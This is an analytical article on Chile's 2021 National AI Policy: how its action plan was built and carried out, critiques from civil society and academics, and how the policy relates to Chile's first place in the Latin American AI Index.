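# Chile's 2021 National AI Policy under Sebastián Piñera: implementation, reception and legacy

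## The 2021 action plan and what became of it

Chile's National AI Policy is a government strategy for researching, using and governing artificial intelligence between 2021 and 2031. President Sebastián Piñera, a centre-right businessman in his second term (March 2018 to March 2022), ordered it. His science minister, Andrés Couve, presented it in October 2021 with an action plan of numbered initiatives. The policy sets principles and objectives but creates no enforceable duties for companies or citizens, so its results depended on what ministries and agencies did to carry out the action plan.

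Piñera ordered a national AI policy in August 2019, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), a report on the public consultation. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (Ministry of Science) was still setting itself up. It had worked with two other ministries to compare foreign AI strategies and search the Chilean state for AI projects, finding more than 30 in design, roll-out or operation. After it presented this analysis to Piñera, he asked for a national policy that drew on opportunities particular to Chile's history, people and territory and included a specific action plan, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*.

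The Senate had started earlier. About a hundred experts worked for seven months on its commission on "future challenges", led by Senator Guido Girardi, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, published by AC3E, an engineering research centre, some of whose researchers took part. The resulting diagnosis, Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia artificial para Chile* (2019), found that Chile had too few specialists to train new ones, no general provision for AI in schools, and research equipment scattered among university departments. It called a national strategy urgent. When the scientists handed it over on 12 September 2019, Piñera joked that he would put US$800 million into AI if Congress passed his tax reform, and they told El Mercurio that they would hold him to it (*Científicos analizan el tsunami cultural que depara la inteligencia artificial*,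 2019). Two of the diagnosis's lead authors then joined the ministry's committee of 12 experts.

The ministry planned to launch the policy in April 2020. Mass protests over inequality, which broke out in October 2019, and then the pandemic pushed the planned date to early 2021, according to *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies. The launch was then postponed again. In *Building resilient technology policy through public participation*, José Guridi, who coordinated the drafting, and his colleagues Pertuzé and Cheyre argue that the delay did some good because the two crises turned a process run by experts into one open to thousands of participants.

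Couve finally presented the policy at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago. Salud Digital (2021) dates the presentation to 28 October 2021, less than five months before Piñera left office.

The text itself is in Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the decree that enacts it. It has four principles:

- AI centred on people's wellbeing, with respect for human rights and security
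- AI for sustainable development
- inclusive AI
- "globalised and evolving" AI, meaning that Chile joins international work on the subject while keeping to a path of its own

The plan has three axes. The first, enabling factors, covers talent, infrastructure and data. The second covers the development and adoption of AI in universities, companies and the state. The third covers ethics, regulation, and social and economic effects, including consumer protection, intellectual property, jobs, cybersecurity and gender. The stated ambition was to pass the OECD average on a range of AI indicators and to lead Latin America within the decade.

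### How the plan is built

The Ministry of Science's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* is essentially a long table. It divides each axis into objectives, each objective into "priority actions", and each priority action into initiatives with a responsible body, a status and a start year. For example, the objective of modernising the state with AI includes a priority action to showcase successful uses of AI in government. Initiative 109 under that action is an AI observatory, listed as a recommendation, with the Ministry of Science responsible and a 2021 start.

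The status column matters most for judging the plan. It labels each item a *recommendation*, *confirmed*, *under way* or *completed*. A recommendation was proposed by participants in the drafting but not yet confirmed by the body that would have to carry it out. A confirmed item had that body's agreement. Completed items date back no further than 2020.

At the launch, the ministry announced 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives. The published plan lists 184 initiatives and gives no totals by status, so the totals below come from counting its entries.

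| Axis | Recommendation | Confirmed | Under way | Completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 39 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 65 |
| Development and adoption | 32 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 48 |
| Ethics, regulation and social and economic effects | 38 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| Whole plan | 109 | 36 | 37 | 2 | 184 |

So on launch day nobody had undertaken to carry out three initiatives in every five. (The two completed ones were a working group on AI in technical education and the addition of AI profiles to a digital training programme.)

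Some of those gaps are to be expected when a young ministry with little money writes a plan for larger ministries to carry out. The labour ministry had confirmed one of the 13 initiatives on work, a job-retraining system with money from the Inter-American Development Bank, and the other 12 were recommendations. But 14 of the 109 recommendations name the Ministry of Science, which wrote the plan, as the only responsible body. By the plan's definition, the ministry had not yet confirmed those 14.

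The third axis looks stronger, with 31 confirmed items, but 19 of them are in the chapter on creative work and intellectual property. There, the patent office and the culture ministry had committed to everything on their list, including following international discussions, holding webinars and organizing heritage data. Only two initiatives in the axis were under way, a network for women in technology and a project on ethical algorithms (discussed below).

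The number of items under way also overstates how much AI work the policy started. Six of the 24 items under way in the first axis were general telecoms projects that Chile would have wanted with or without AI. They include the 5G spectrum tender, some 9,000 kilometres of optical fibre (with five of its six zones already awarded), public wifi points and faster internet for schools. The plan also lists free e-commerce courses for small firms as an AI initiative. Of the 37 items under way across the plan, 12 had begun in 2019 or 2020, before the policy existed.

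The plan's table of initiatives contains editing errors. Initiative 41 repeats initiative 29 word for word but gives it a different status. Initiative 167, on giving the Ministry of Science a seat on the cybersecurity committee, has the description of a training scheme listed two entries earlier. The plan dates from October 2021, yet three items marked "under way" have a start year of 2022. These errors change the totals by a few items at most, but they suggest that nobody was using the table as a working tool.

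### Bills that were already moving

Initiative 50 asked for the personal data protection bill to be given "immediate discussion", the highest urgency in Chilean legislative procedure. Michelle Bachelet's government had sent the bill to Congress in March 2017, and more than four years later it was still in its first chamber. The plan classed the initiative as a recommendation, meaning that no one had agreed to carry it out, even though Piñera had the power as president to set the bill's urgency himself and the plan listed the Presidency first among the responsible bodies.

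Two years later, the first recommendation on regulation in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) was still to give urgency to the data protection and cybersecurity bills. Congress passed the data protection bill in 2024, under President Gabriel Boric, and it became Law 21.719 that December. The law creates a data protection agency that can issue fines, and lets people object to decisions based on automated processing of their data. It set 1 December 2026 as the date for its main provisions to take effect. This is probably the most important legal change for AI in Chile on the plan's list. It is very hard to tell what the policy contributed to it, because the bill was older than the policy, moved slowly after it, and passed under another government.

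Cybersecurity followed a similar course, but faster. Initiative 162 (confirmed) was for the Ministry of Science to join the debate on a framework law for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so that the law would take account of AI. Initiative 163 (a recommendation) was to include AI topics in the bill to create a national cybersecurity agency. Piñera's government sent the framework bill to Congress in March 2022, in its last days. It became Law 21.663 in April 2024, and the agency opened in January 2025. But the interior ministry was preparing this legislation for its own reasons, and the plan's wording presupposes the bills. The two initiatives were only meant to give AI a place in them, a much smaller aim than creating the law and the agency.

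### Projects with a life of their own

Initiative 40, which appears to be the most expensive item in the plan, is a submarine cable between Chile and the Asia-Pacific region, intended to make the country South America's gateway to that region. The plan gives its start year as 2019, when the telecoms authority began a feasibility study. In January 2024 the state infrastructure company Desarrollo País and Google announced the Humboldt cable, which will run about 14,800 kilometres from Valparaíso to Sydney by way of French Polynesia. They later gave 2027 as the target for starting service. From Sydney, traffic can reach Asia over existing cables. The cable project was already under way when the AI policy was published in 2021, and the policy had no visible effect on it.

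Initiative 120 covers pilots, training and good-practice guides for public bodies that buy or build automated decision systems. It became the Ethical Algorithms project of Adolfo Ibáñez University in Santiago, which has produced guides, tools and model rules and has run pilots with nine public and private organisations. The finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda) reported that when the university presented two of the tools to the public sector, Aisén Etcheverry, by then Boric's science minister, called them part of the AI policy's action plan. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) also presents the 2021 policy as the first in a series of measures on the responsible use of AI in government. These measures include guidelines under which public buyers should first ask whether AI is the right tool.

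The documents did appear in that order, but the project dates from 2020, before the policy. The innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank and ANID, Chile's national research agency, funded it. The university would very likely have done this work without the policy. The policy may have given other agencies a reason to use the results, but even that took time: in 2023 UNESCO still found no rules for procuring AI systems, only "some measures" in progress.

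### Ideas that began with the policy

If the plan was going to cause anything, the place to look is among initiatives that had no earlier life. Their record is thin.

The plan recommended a census of AI in the state (initiative 72, for 2022) and a public observatory to display the results (initiative 109, for 2021). These were modest proposals, and the ministry had already done a rough count in 2019, when it found those 30-odd projects. Other initiatives depended on them, including a roadmap for choosing which parts of the state should adopt AI first (initiative 105), which was to use the census data. No official census or observatory like those proposed seems to have followed. Outside government, Adolfo Ibáñez University has kept a public repository of algorithms used by the state, which partly serves the same purpose. UNESCO's 2023 recommendations included better data collection on the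 use of AI.

Regulatory sandboxes (122) had firmer backing. A sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The economy ministry had confirmed the sandbox for 2021, and Guridi and colleagues count it among the plan's key initiatives, with healthcare, logistics and fintech already chosen as its sectors. Two years later, UNESCO advised Chile to "explore" sandboxes for critical uses of AI, which suggests that none was running. The idea resurfaced in the AI bill of May 2024, which is still before Congress.

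Initiative 119 proposed new institutions that could oversee AI systems throughout their life cycle, such as a government ethics committee. The plan made the Ministry of Science solely responsible, set 2021 as the start year and listed the initiative as a recommendation. Chile has no such supervisor. The AI bill, as the government sent it to Congress, would give the task to the new data protection agency.

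Two of the three ideas came back in a government bill, which may be the strongest argument that the policy influenced regulation. That influence would have consisted of keeping proposals in circulation, though. Sandboxes and AI supervisors were by then standard items in the international debate, above all in the European Union's AI Act, so Chilean drafters in 2024 could have thought of them without the plan's proposals, such as initiative 119.

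### CENIA and the achievements the government claims

Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), the decree that enacts the 2024 update of the policy, gives the government's own account of what has been done since 2021. Its list includes the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), doctoral scholarships with a focus on AI, 5G networks, the first AI doctorate in Chile and Latin America, and Ethical Algorithms.

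CENIA is the best-known name on that list, but no numbered initiative in the action plan mentions it. The closest is initiative 78, funding for a "Millennium Institute" in AI, which was only a recommendation for 2022 and belongs to a different grant scheme from CENIA's. CENIA's core funding comes from ANID's basal programme, which existed long before the policy and supports centres of excellence in any scientific field. Its researchers applied in the programme's 2021 competition, and ANID awarded them grant FB210017.

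Some of the same people were involved in both the policy and CENIA. Álvaro Soto, a computer scientist at the Catholic University, sat on the policy's expert committee and became CENIA's director, according to Mediabanco's report on a later reunion of the committee. Etcheverry sat on the same committee as head of ANID, which answers to the Ministry of Science. Two years of national discussion about AI probably made an AI centre more appealing in a competition run by ANID. But this points only to a favourable climate, to which the Senate's diagnosis and worldwide excitement about AI also contributed.

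Initiative 25 describes the scholarships as a pilot from 2020, which set aside grants for doctorates abroad in AI and the "technological revolution". The pilot came after Piñera's 2019 order but before the policy was published in 2021, so only the drafting of the policy could have prompted it. The plan contains no initiative to found a doctorate, but it does include a revision of accreditation criteria for computing programmes (initiative 73, under way in 2021). The Senate's experts had complained that Chilean evaluators undervalue conference papers, which is where AI researchers mostly publish. A change there might have made it easier to start a new degree, but it is unclear whether it did.

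### Money and monitoring

When the policy was launched, Semanario Local, a local news outlet, reported public investment of 26 billion pesos, or roughly US$32 million at the exchange rate of the time. That presumably excludes the telecoms works. The action plan has no budget column, so there is no way to match the figure to initiatives or tell how much of it was new. Guridi and colleagues mention a US$5 million grant for economic recovery through AI, which fits initiative 86, a technology programme of the state development agency Corfo. The Senate's scientists often compared Chile with France, which was spending 1.5 billion euros.

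The action plan also lacks deadlines, although the decree says it includes time frames for execution over the coming decade. It lists start years, nearly all of them between 2019 and 2022, and only one entry has a range that runs later, to 2025. About half of the initiatives were to start in 2022, and Piñera left office that March, in effect leaving much of the plan to his successor.

Guridi and colleagues report that more than a year after the policy's publication, Piñera's successor, Boric, was still implementing it, whereas comparable strategies in Mexico and Argentina had lapsed when the governments that wrote them left office. They were well placed to know, though at least Guridi had a stake in the answer. They do not say which initiatives were under way.

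The decree made an interministerial committee responsible for execution, but there appears to be no official progress report that goes through the 184 initiatives. The OECD's register, which relies on information from a national contact point, states that the plan "provides a mechanism to monitor each action", but the only mechanism it describes is the allocation of responsibilities. It also lists the policy as not having been evaluated. In 2023 UNESCO advised Chile to create early ways of assessing implementation, which implies that it had none that worked. The government included regular checks in the next plan. Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026* (2024) announces 177 actions, a hundred of them due before Boric left office, with 14 ministries checking progress twice a year.

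## Assessments by civil society and academics

There is no official evaluation of the National AI Policy, so most judgements of it come from outside the Ministry of Science. Many concern how the ministry wrote the policy and whom it listened to, because critics could examine these before there were any results.

### Who took part

In 2020 the ministry published a provisional table of contents and invited anyone to contribute. About 1,300 people took part in 70 meetings that they organised themselves. The ministry held another 69 meetings across all of Chile's regions, with 400 people, and ran 15 webinars with more than 5,300 attendees, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's decree. These figures add up to the total of about 7,000 participants in Ministerio de Ciencia's consultation report, though the decree's preamble puts the total at more than 8,000, without a breakdown. Three in four of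 the 7,000 attended webinars, which can teach people a lot but give them little chance to shape a text.

The ministry then put a full draft online for comment from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. It received 209 responses, 180 from individuals and 29 from organisations. The respondents were not representative of Chile's population, as 71% were men, half lived in the Santiago region, and 59% had a master's degree or a doctorate. No one responded from Antofagasta, O'Higgins or Maule.

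Most respondents supported the draft. Its general objective had 87% support, and teaching AI skills in schools had 94%. The least popular of its six principles, "globalised AI", had 81%.

The consultation report describes, objective by objective, what the ministry changed in the draft. The ministry cut the six principles to four, folding "safe AI" and "AI in society" into "inclusive AI", and added an objective on training workers. In one of the few changes for which the report gives a clear reason, the ministry moved talent ahead of infrastructure in the first axis because respondents had worried that buying equipment would come before educating people.

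### What Derechos Digitales objected to

Derechos Digitales found that the online form gave it too little space and also sent a separate critique, *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The non-profit, founded in Chile in 2005, works on human rights in digital settings across Latin America.

Derechos Digitales began with the draft policy's general objective, which was to "empower the country" in using and developing AI. The draft's first principle, however, promised people a better quality of life, and the organization asked which aim the policy served. It added that a country is an abstraction, made up of people whose interests sometimes conflict, so "empowering the country" does not specify who would benefit.

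The ministry rewrote the objective, which now ends with sustainable development and a better quality of life. This fixes the inconsistency but not the problem of conflicting interests. According to the consultation report, the ministry made the change in response to comments on presentation, because the draft had split the objective into a mission and a vision. However, the draft contains only a single objective.

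Derechos Digitales also wanted each priority action to name who would carry it out and by when, as Chile's open-government plans do. It cited an action on telecoms alliances in South America, under which the telecoms authority would promote "multiple initiatives". Because these initiatives were unspecified, it was impossible to check whether the action had been carried out. But the ministry had announced in the draft that specific actions would come with the final version, and they did. In the Ministerio de Ciencia's action plan, the first item under the corresponding objective is the 5G auction, divided into four tenders for named frequency bands.

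The action plan lists responsible bodies and start years, which is about half of what Derechos Digitales asked for. It still has no deadlines, and most of the initiatives were only recommendations. Some of the responsible bodies are also vaguely defined. For example, Initiative 29, on placing doctoral students in technology companies, is assigned to "technology industries", with no specific organisation named.

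The lack of a diagnosis of AI in Chile was a more serious problem, and the ministry largely acknowledged it. It wrote in the draft that well-targeted policies need a baseline, and that Chile had no reliable official measure of AI adoption in industry. The ministry had only partial data, such as one survey in which 78% of companies did not use the data they held and another in which 2.2% analysed big data. Derechos Digitales argued that a proper account of AI in Chile should come before the policy, since otherwise nobody can tell which gaps the priority actions are meant to close.

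In the final text, the ministry still concedes that Chile lacks indicators and baselines on the use and productivity of AI, and makes creating them an objective. Without a baseline from 2021, it is very hard to show that AI use in Chile grew faster because of the policy.

### Human rights or ethics

The deepest disagreement was about what should constrain AI. The ministry had put ethics and law together in the last of the policy's three axes. In the draft, it argued that ethical dilemmas have no single answer and that each society has to debate them locally. It had a reason to insist on this, since none of the 84 AI ethics guidelines in one review came from Latin America or Africa.

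Derechos Digitales replied that ethical principles lack the universal agreement that human rights have. Chile had already accepted binding human rights obligations, which apply to technology even without a local consensus. The organisation therefore wanted the legal framework moved to the first axis, as a condition for any use of AI. It also wanted companies, not only the state, to be accountable for protecting rights.

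The two positions were similar in principle and differed mainly over enforcement. In the draft, the ministry listed dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination as rights that AI could threaten, and it wanted AI governance to respect fundamental rights. But the draft also proposed classifying uses of AI by how critical they were through self-regulation, and warned against over-regulating the sector. If companies do the classifying, the protection of these rights depends on their willingness to recognise the risks.

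The final policy moved somewhat closer to Derechos Digitales' position. Its first principle includes "unrestricted respect" for human rights, where the draft had referred to wellbeing and avoiding harm. The passage on updating data protection law moved from the ethics chapter to the first axis, broadly as the organisation had suggested for legal rules in general, but its wording became somewhat weaker. In the draft, the ministry had called the lack of adequate rules a debt that Chile urgently had to remedy, while the final version commits to promoting the "pending legislative work".

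It is unclear whether the critique caused any of these changes. Other respondents may have asked for the same things, and the consultation report does not link changes to particular comments. The ministry also could not grant Derechos Digitales' request in full, because making companies liable for harm requires a law rather than a decree approving a policy.

### Alerta Niñez and optimism about technology

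Derechos Digitales thought the draft treated more AI as good in itself. It argued that promoting AI projects without a diagnosis showing a need was "techno-optimism". The ministry had described AI as a sociotechnical system, in which society and the technology shape each other, but had made little use of the idea.

Derechos Digitales' main example was Alerta Niñez ("Child Alert"), a government programme that scores children by their estimated risk of having their rights violated, so that local offices can reach the most vulnerable early. The organisation said the draft presented the programme as a success although no public evaluation existed, and it doubted that the programme was AI. Errors in the scores can bring officials into a family's life needlessly or leave a child without help.

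The page that Derechos Digitales cited does not name Alerta Niñez. The ministry's example there is a social development ministry system that gives early warning of children who may drop out of school. Alerta Niñez belonged to the same ministry, so Derechos Digitales may have recognised it from a loose description or confused two systems. The objection holds either way, because the page lists several "success cases" in government and includes no evaluation of any of them.

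The broader criticism that the policy is too optimistic is only partly fair. The ministry warned in the draft that public bodies were buying systems they did not understand, and that misuse by the state could harm society. But the final text is more optimistic than the draft about economic growth. The draft cited an Inter-American Development Bank estimate that AI could add one percentage point to Chile's growth rate by 2035. The final version uses the same estimate to support the much stronger claim that the country's future growth "depends on AI".

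### The form, and the ministry's case for the process

The online form limited comments to 1,500 characters, perhaps 250 words, whereas contributors to the earlier stage had used a text document. Derechos Digitales considered the limit far too low for a critical reading of the draft. It also objected that people had been unable to question the policy's overall structure at either stage.

Derechos Digitales also objected to the agreement scales, on which respondents rated each principle and objective from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". No more than 14% chose "neither agree nor disagree" on any item, although the organisation had expected people to drift towards the middle option. Its second argument, that people can like an idea but reject the way the ministry has put it, is stronger. Someone who wanted safe AI but found the draft's section on it useless could easily have been counted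 among the 89% in favour.

The ministry argued that AI affects too much of society to be left to experts, and that the meetings and webinars let people learn about the technology while they discussed it. It wrote that this mattered especially in Latin America, where countries have to close gaps in knowledge while taking part in global debates. This is a good reason to hold webinars, but a weaker reason to count everyone who attended as a co-author. In the draft, the ministry also called the first stage of participation unprecedented among AI strategies internationally, but that claim does not appear in the same passage of the final text.

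At the launch, Undersecretary of Science Carolina Torrealba told Semanario Local that working with leading experts had helped build an ethical position and a path of concrete action. Despite its objections, Derechos Digitales congratulated the ministry on seeking participation and acknowledged that both the ministry and the expert committee had been open to civil society throughout.

### How Chile compared with its neighbours

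In February 2022 Derechos Digitales published a comparison of how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay had consulted people on their AI strategies. Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*, used six criteria:

- accessibility and openness, including for people with disabilities or without Spanish
- information and transparency, such as enough notice and time to comment
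- diversity of gender, region and social group
- effectiveness of the consultation, meaning clear rules and satisfied participants
- effective public engagement, measured by the number and independence of contributors
- accountability and traceability, meaning that people can see what became of their comments

They sent a questionnaire on these criteria to participants in each country and filled in the rest from official documents. They then placed each process on a seven-level ladder, from contributing to a ready-made programme to controlling decisions and resources.

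Chile did well in several respects. The ministry had publicised the process through several channels, given 30 days' notice and allowed about six weeks for comments. The informants reported no technical, financial, bureaucratic or geographic barriers. The process drew 209 contributions, more than the 155 for Chile's earlier cybersecurity policy.

The result on diversity was poor. The ministry had no data on marginalised groups, made no special provision for blind people and did not translate the draft into indigenous languages. Two of the three Chilean informants were "little satisfied" and one was "somewhat satisfied". One informant complained of leading questions and of differences between the text experts had discussed and the text put out for consultation.

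The informants also thought that the expert committee lacked a mix of disciplines. Its 12 members did include two economists, two lawyers and a specialist in public administration. But the draft lists no member with qualifications in sociology, philosophy or the arts, which fits the informants' complaint that the policy neglected the social and cultural side of AI.

Chile did worst on accountability, where Hernández and colleagues found nothing positive in how the ministry had handled comments. That is slightly harsh, since the ministry had published the contributions and its report on what it changed. Still, the ministry seldom explained in the report why it accepted a suggestion, and it did not list the ones it rejected. The researchers also fault all four countries for not mentioning later rounds of dialogue. They are wrong about Chile, at least on paper, because the draft called for open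 deliberation when the policy was updated.

The study's evidence on Chile is thin because three informants cannot represent thousands of participants. Its acknowledgements name three Chileans. One of them, Patricio Velasco, worked for Derechos Digitales and was a contact for its critique of the draft. Another, the literature professor Carolina Gainza, later became undersecretary of science under Boric and, as Mediabanco reported, took part in the ministry's later meeting with AI researchers. The study also contradicts itself on the outcome. According to its chapter on Chile, the informants thought that the ministry had partly taken their contributions into account, but according to its comparison, they thought it had not.

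All four countries ended up on the third level, "consultation", where people can comment but officials decide and need not use what they hear. This seems right for Chile, but its consultation was very different from Uruguay's, which got the same rating. Uruguay's drew only six organisations and 20 comments, yet the government answered each comment and gave reasons when it rejected one. Chile reached far more people but told them much less about what happened to their views. None of the criteria covers whether a strategy survives a change of government, which would have counted in Chile's favour.

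### Academic criticism

In *Política nacional de inteligencia artificial: Desafíos para la libertad* (2022), the legal scholar María Labbé discusses the policy with a concern for freedom of thought. She takes AI to mean machines that reason as a human being would. She argues that people who accept the benefits of such machines and ignore the dangers put their own ability to think freely at risk.

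Her premise is stronger than the policy's own definitions of AI. One of these, from the OECD, covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, whether or not it reasons like a person. But her argument does not really depend on the premise, because a recommendation system can narrow what people read and watch without reasoning.

The policy does little to address this danger. Its introduction cites film and song recommendations as an example of how AI already surrounds people, without suggesting that they might be a problem, and the draft did not include freedom of thought among the threatened rights it named. The most relevant measure is the objective of teaching critical thinking about AI in schools, but Initiative 3, which would have added this to the curriculum, was only a recommendation.

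In *La intersección de la inteligencia artificial y los derechos humanos*, Smart and Coddou (2024) analyse Chile's foreign policy on AI using the international relations theories of constructivism, which holds that a state's identity and values shape what it wants, and realism, which holds that states pursue power and advantage. They argue that Chile has made human rights part of its national identity and presents itself abroad as their defender, but that it also faces strategic challenges in this role.

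The 2021 policy can be read in constructivist terms, as a country acting on its values, or in realist terms, as a small country looking for influence. It commits Chile to human rights and to the OECD's AI principles, and it also aims to make the country a regional leader and a technology hub for the southern hemisphere. In the draft, the ministry wanted Latin America to negotiate on AI principles as a bloc, with Chile in a leading role.

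Telling the theories apart requires cases where protecting rights would put Chile at a disadvantage. The draft's preference for self-regulation is slight evidence for the realists, because the ministry justified it as a way to avoid holding back development. The policy itself probably did little to create Chile's position abroad, since by 2020, before it was published, Chile had already signed up to the OECD principles and joined a UN advisory group on AI.

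Claudia López, a computer scientist at Federico Santa María Technical University and an associate researcher at CENIA, later told Semanario Local that the 2021 policy had seemed to address employability, culture and digital violence less well than its successor. The 2021 policy did cover work and culture, but she has a strong case on employment, where nearly all of the plan's initiatives were only recommendations.

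## Chile's first place in the Latin American AI index

Chile has come first in every edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), an annual comparison of how far the region's countries have developed, adopted and governed AI. CENIA leads the index, together with the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC). The Chilean government has credited the 2021 policy for the country's ranking. The ranking is the closest thing to a measured result of the policy, but most of what the index measures has little to do with government strategies.

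### How a country gets its score

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, the index's third edition, scored 19 countries on more than 100 sub-indicators. These belong to three dimensions:

- enabling factors, meaning digital infrastructure, data and human talent
- research, development and adoption, which runs from academic papers and patents to start-ups and the use of AI apps
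- governance, which covers national strategies, participation in international bodies, and regulation

Each country gets a score from 0 to 100 on each sub-indicator. The researchers combine these scores into indicators, then into sub-dimensions, dimensions and a total, with weights at each level. Governance makes up 25% of the total, and the other two dimensions together make up 75%. The researchers kept the share for governance low because they think the region is still immature in this area. Countries with more than 60 points count as "pioneers", those with 35 to 60 as "adopters" and the rest as "explorers".

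The indicator for national AI strategies is the one most directly related to the 2021 policy. The researchers scored its 18 equally weighted items using official documents, an ECLAC database and a survey of governments. Chile's marks in 2025 were as follows.

| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 100 | Officially adopted |
| Age | 33.3 | Dates from 2019–2021 |
| Issuing authority | 66.7 | A ministry, not the presidency |
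| Update | 100 | Updated, or has a date for an update |
| Evaluation | 50 | Informal or partial mechanism |
| Coordination between institutions | 100 | Clear mechanism |
| Ten topics, such as ethics, data, gender and sustainability | 100 each | The strategy covers each one |
| Budget | 50 | Mentions a budget but gives no amount |
| Roadmap | 100 | Mentions an implementation plan |

The marks add up to 1,600, which divided by 18 gives 88.9. This figure makes up half of Chile's score for "vision and institutions". The other half comes from public involvement in writing the strategy and from having an institution to carry it out. Chile got 100 for both, which brings the score to 94.4. Vision and institutions count for 50% of the governance dimension, international links (62.5) for 20% and regulation (78.4) for 30%. That gives Chile 83.2 for governance, which contributes 20.8 points to its total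 of 70.56.

A strategy earns most of these marks for its contents and hardly any for its implementation. Ten of the 18 items are topics for which any coverage earns full marks. The roadmap item is scored the same way, so an action plan like Chile's, full of unconfirmed recommendations, would score as well as one that every ministry had signed. Soto and colleagues themselves list as a main finding that AI governance in the region has many plans and little action, and they warn that strategies without budgets or indicators may remain mere declarations.

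The scoring of public involvement is similarly lenient. A country gets full marks if it consulted citizens in more than one way and included government, universities, industry, civil society and the general public. Chile clearly did both. But the researchers did not score whether officials answered the comments, which is where Hernández and colleagues had found Chile weakest.

### Four editions

The index's first edition, in 2023, covered only 12 countries, according to ILIA's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index* website. The fourth came out on 20 October 2026, and *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that Chile led for the fourth year running. Brazil and Uruguay came second and third in each of the last three editions.

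| Edition | Countries | Chile | Brazil | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 73.07 | 69.30 | 64.98 |
| 2025 | 19 | 70.56 | 67.39 | 62.32 |
| 2026 | 20 | 71.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 |

The scores do not show whether Chile is getting better or worse at AI, because the method keeps changing. The 2023 edition concentrated on enabling factors, and the next one began to measure the use of AI. In 2025 the researchers added 28 sub-indicators and changed how they put data on a common scale and filled in missing values. They state that the 2025 results are not fully comparable with those of 2024, so Chile's 2.5-point fall in 2025 is very weak evidence of a decline.

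The 2026 edition changed the index again, adding Trinidad and Tobago, the cost of paid generative AI tools, and broader measures of computing capacity and professional skills, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Belaich's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that this edition has 126 indicators.

Gaps between countries within one edition are more informative, since the same method applies to every country. Chile's lead over Brazil has stayed between 3 and 4 points. Its lead over Uruguay was about 8 points in 2024 and 2025 but only 4.4 in 2026. The narrowing may be due partly to real progress by Uruguay and partly to the new indicators.

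### Where Chile does well and badly

In 2025 Chile had the region's highest score for data availability, with 66 points, according to ILIA's website. It also stood out in the use of generative AI. Only seven of the 19 countries had researchers taking part in elite international AI conferences, and Chile and Brazil dominated that group. This is a good sign for a country of Chile's size, because these conferences are selective and judged by people from outside Chile.

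Chile's lowest governance score was 25 out of 100, for participation in technical standards. Chile was only an observer on one of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) subcommittees on AI and information security, while Brazil and Peru were full members of both. The low score pulled Chile down to joint tenth place for international links, well short of the 2021 policy's aim of joining global work on AI.

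Chile also came tenth on cybersecurity, behind Paraguay and Cuba. The scores come from the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The ITU assesses laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation in this one field, whereas ILIA combines scores from many fields in which a relatively rich and well-connected country tends to do well. The timing was also unfavourable to Chile because its cybersecurity agency had not yet opened.

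The 2026 results show weaknesses that matter more to the economy. Corvalán reports that Chile still lags in infrastructure and business adoption of AI. Uruguay leads the region in adoption among small, medium and large companies, according to TeleSemana. Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to the headline of El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026).

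Being first in Latin America is also a modest achievement by world standards. The 2026 edition compares the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore, and Corvalán says Chile is far behind countries in Europe and Asia in infrastructure, research and adoption.

### Did the policy put Chile first?

The policy could have raised Chile's score directly, because countries get marks for having a strategy, or indirectly, by improving things like research and training.

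In the 2025 index, vision and institutions made up 12.5% of the total score, and Chile got 11.8 of those 12.5 points. Mexico, which had no strategy, got none. If Chile had also got none and its other scores had stayed the same, its total would have been about 58.8, and it would have come third, behind Brazil and Uruguay.

So the marks for strategy were worth two places. The 2021 policy contributed at most that much, since without it Chile would probably have adopted another strategy by 2025. The Senate's experts were already calling for one in 2019, and eight other countries in the index had one. Some of the marks are also due to Boric's government, which updated the policy in 2024, although the item for updating is worth only a third of a point in the total.

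A country can earn most of the marks for vision and institutions without having a strategy in use. Argentina scored 69.9 although it had let the strategy it launched in 2019 lapse. With that score in place of its own, Chile would have had a total of 67.5, still just above Brazil's 67.4.

More importantly, the strategy marks cannot explain why Chile is ahead of Brazil, because Brazil did better on them. Brazil also won the governance dimension as a whole, by 92.9 to 83.2. Without governance, and with the other two dimensions keeping their relative weights, Chile would have 66.3 points, Brazil 58.9 and Uruguay 57.2. Chile's lead over Brazil would more than double. **Chile needed a strategy to keep up with its closest rivals, but it beat them on everything else.**

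The case for an indirect effect of the policy is weak. The enabling factors include broadband speed, internet use, data centres, secure servers, households with computers, science education and English skills. Soto and colleagues describe these as conditions for AI that are not exclusively about AI. National income is not an indicator, but it helps to pay for most of them, and some, such as the affordability of smartphones, depend on it closely. The other dimension includes research spending, patents and the share of manufacturing that is high-tech, which also change slowly.

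The action plan did include some things that ILIA measures. The 5G tender should have improved Chile's score for 5G coverage, and scholarships may eventually add to its researchers. But the policy contributed little to either. A student who started a doctorate after the policy came out would hardly have had time to build a research record by 2025.

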